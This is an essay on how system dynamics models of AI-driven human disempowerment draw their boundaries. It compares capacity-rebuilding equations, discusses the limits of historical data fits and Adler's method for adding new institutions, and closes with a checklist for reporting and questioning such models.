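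Guliyeva and colleagues added data centres to a 2004 version of World3. In their model, a share of industrial output goes to AI and creates pollution, with one coefficient for carbon and another for electronic waste. Long-lived pollution peaks 4 percent higher than in the standard run and is 45 percent higher in 2100.

They left everything else in the model alone, so the whole difference must come from the added link. However, AI in this model can pollute but cannot replace workers or raise productivity. They expected the extra pollution and present the result as a proof of concept. They had first tried to build a full AI sector, but scaled the plan back because it needed too much data.

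### Several boundaries side by side

The rebuilding rate p has the same weakness as the Sussex group's technical progress: it is set outside the model and requires no resources. In reality, experienced officials train new ones, so rebuilding should slow down when few of them are left. A modeller can represent this by making the yearly gain pC(1 − C), which depends on both the remaining and the missing capacity.

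The table compares three assumptions about rebuilding, with p at 0.05 and full delegation from the start. The values in the last column apply if people start using their capacity again when delegation ends.

| What rebuilds capacity | C after 3 years | C after 20 years | C in the long run | If delegation ends after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in Sahoo's equation | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0 | C stays at 0.02 |
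| Outside effort, p(1 − C) | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.23 | C is back at 0.5 in about 8 years |
| People who still have the skill, pC(1 − C) | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0 | C is back at 0.5 in nearly 60 years |

When rebuilding depends on the people who are left, the model again reaches Sahoo's endpoint, but now includes a reason for it. This version therefore supports the claim of irreversibility better. Recovery is still possible in principle, but a society that needs 60 years to recover may not care much about the difference between that and never recovering.

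Comparing versions like this is more informative than picking the most realistic one, because it shows what people need to find out. In this case, they need to find out whether a government could bring in trainers from outside, such as from universities or other countries, after its own experts had gone.

A modeller building a full model of disempowerment could reasonably start with eight versions, covering every combination of capability, policy and opinion as exogenous or endogenous. If the loss of influence is self-reinforcing in the four versions where capability is endogenous, but externally driven in the four where it is exogenous, the conclusion depends on how the model treats capability. If six of the eight versions agree on a conclusion, that doesn't make it 75 percent likely, because the versions share most of their equations and the modeller chose all of them.

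It also matters who draws the boundaries. Martin and colleagues argue that each person's theory of what causes a problem is necessarily incomplete, because nobody can see the whole of society. They recommend building models with the people a system will affect. A civil servant, for example, might include a union that a modeller has never heard of. In the 1970s, Forrester similarly asked critics who had a better model of the world to publish it in as much detail as his own, so that people could compare the assumptions.

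### What testing cannot settle

The three versions of the capacity model differ by only about two points after three years, although their long-run results range from 0 to 0.23. A survey of officials' skills could easily have an error larger than that two-point difference. Models with different boundaries can fit the same history equally well, and a new link usually has a short history.

Sahoo's data illustrate the problem. US federal spending on what Sahoo classifies as prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. It never returned to its old level, although the economy had recovered by about 2013. Sahoo takes this as evidence that institutions do not rebuild lost capacity.

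If spending is a fair measure of capacity, at least two versions of the equation lead to $92 billion in 2024:

| Version | 2012 | 2024 | 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 2.8% a year, no rebuilding | $130 billion | $92 billion | $52 billion |
| Loss of 9% a year, rebuilding rate p = 0.14 | $107 billion | $92 billion | $91 billion |

One version predicts that the decline will continue, while in the other it has already ended. The figures for the years in between could help distinguish the two versions. But AI made very few of these decisions before 2024, so even a complete series would provide little evidence of how delegation affects capacity.

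Modellers have disagreed for decades about how much weight a good fit deserves. Sterman wrote in 1983 that matching historical data is a necessary but weak test, since a modeller can always find equations that match a set of data. Featherston and Doolan's *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics* still counts the field's disagreement about historical data among the pertinent criticisms of the method. A good fit may also test only half of a loop, as the school results did for Park and colleagues' model.

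World3's scenarios can now be compared with about 50 years of data, but the comparisons disagree about which fits best. Guliyeva and colleagues report that a 2008 comparison found the standard run closest to the record, while a 2021 comparison found a better fit with two other scenarios. One of those two ends in a severe collapse caused by pollution, and the other has fast technical progress and no collapse. Guliyeva and colleagues see the agreement with data as support for the model's structure. But if scenarios with such different endings fit about equally well, we can't yet use the data to determine which ending to expect.

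Another limit is that a model's set of variables is fixed. Adler (2026) points out in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* that new institutions, strategies and technologies can appear in an ordinary system dynamics model only if the modeller has already provided for them. Somebody modelling Britain in 1800 might have included landowners, labourers and Parliament, but not trade unions or mass political parties. However she varied the parameters, labourers in her model could not have gained influence through unions and parties, as they later did.

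New institutions could also make things worse. Adler notes that policies often create agencies and interest groups that shape later policy. A ministry that depends on AI, for example, might fight to keep using it.

Adler suggests letting a model settle and then adding a possible new institution, with stated assumptions about how long it lasts and what it affects. The institution may disappear, coexist with what is already there or reorganise the system. In Sahoo's equation, for example, capacity falls to 0.16 after ten years of full delegation. If a training agency with a p of 0.05 opens at that point, capacity rises to 0.23 instead of falling towards zero.

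The modeller still has to think of the institution first. Adler also proposes a more ambitious method: a second model generates new structures by combining existing ones, and those that last longest shape what comes next. So far this method has worked on strings of symbols and not on societies. Adler says researchers don't yet know whether adding possible institutions reveals weaknesses that ordinary sensitivity analysis misses.

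Until they do, a modeller can add a few institutions that her critics consider likely and qualify her verdict as "self-reinforcing, given the institutions in the model", which is a claim she can defend.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a model's boundary:

- the question and the time horizon
- the boundary chart, with a reason for each classification
- everything that raises and lowers each stock, with a reason for any missing inflow or outflow
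- the equations, and which of their numbers come from measurements
- the run with frozen inputs and the run with inputs returned to their old values, including the dates and how long each run continued
- the links that the modeller cut, restored or replaced, and what happened to the verdict and the ranking of policies
- the results of varying the parameters, separately from the results of changing the boundary
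- at least one rival boundary that fits the same history, and an observation that could tell the two apart

Most of this fits on two pages. If there is room for only one extra table, it should probably list the model's conclusion under each boundary, since readers can't work that out from the equations without running the model.

Anyone who reads that disempowerment is self-reinforcing can ask:

- Does the model compute people's influence, or something easier to measure, such as employment?
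- Which loop keeps the loss going when every outside input is constant, and has anybody measured its weakest link?
- Do the equations allow lost influence to return at all?
- Can voters, governments and investors in the model react to what is happening?
- When the modeller calls the result robust, did she change the equations or only the numbers in them?
- What would somebody who doubts the conclusion have put inside the boundary, and did anyone run that version?
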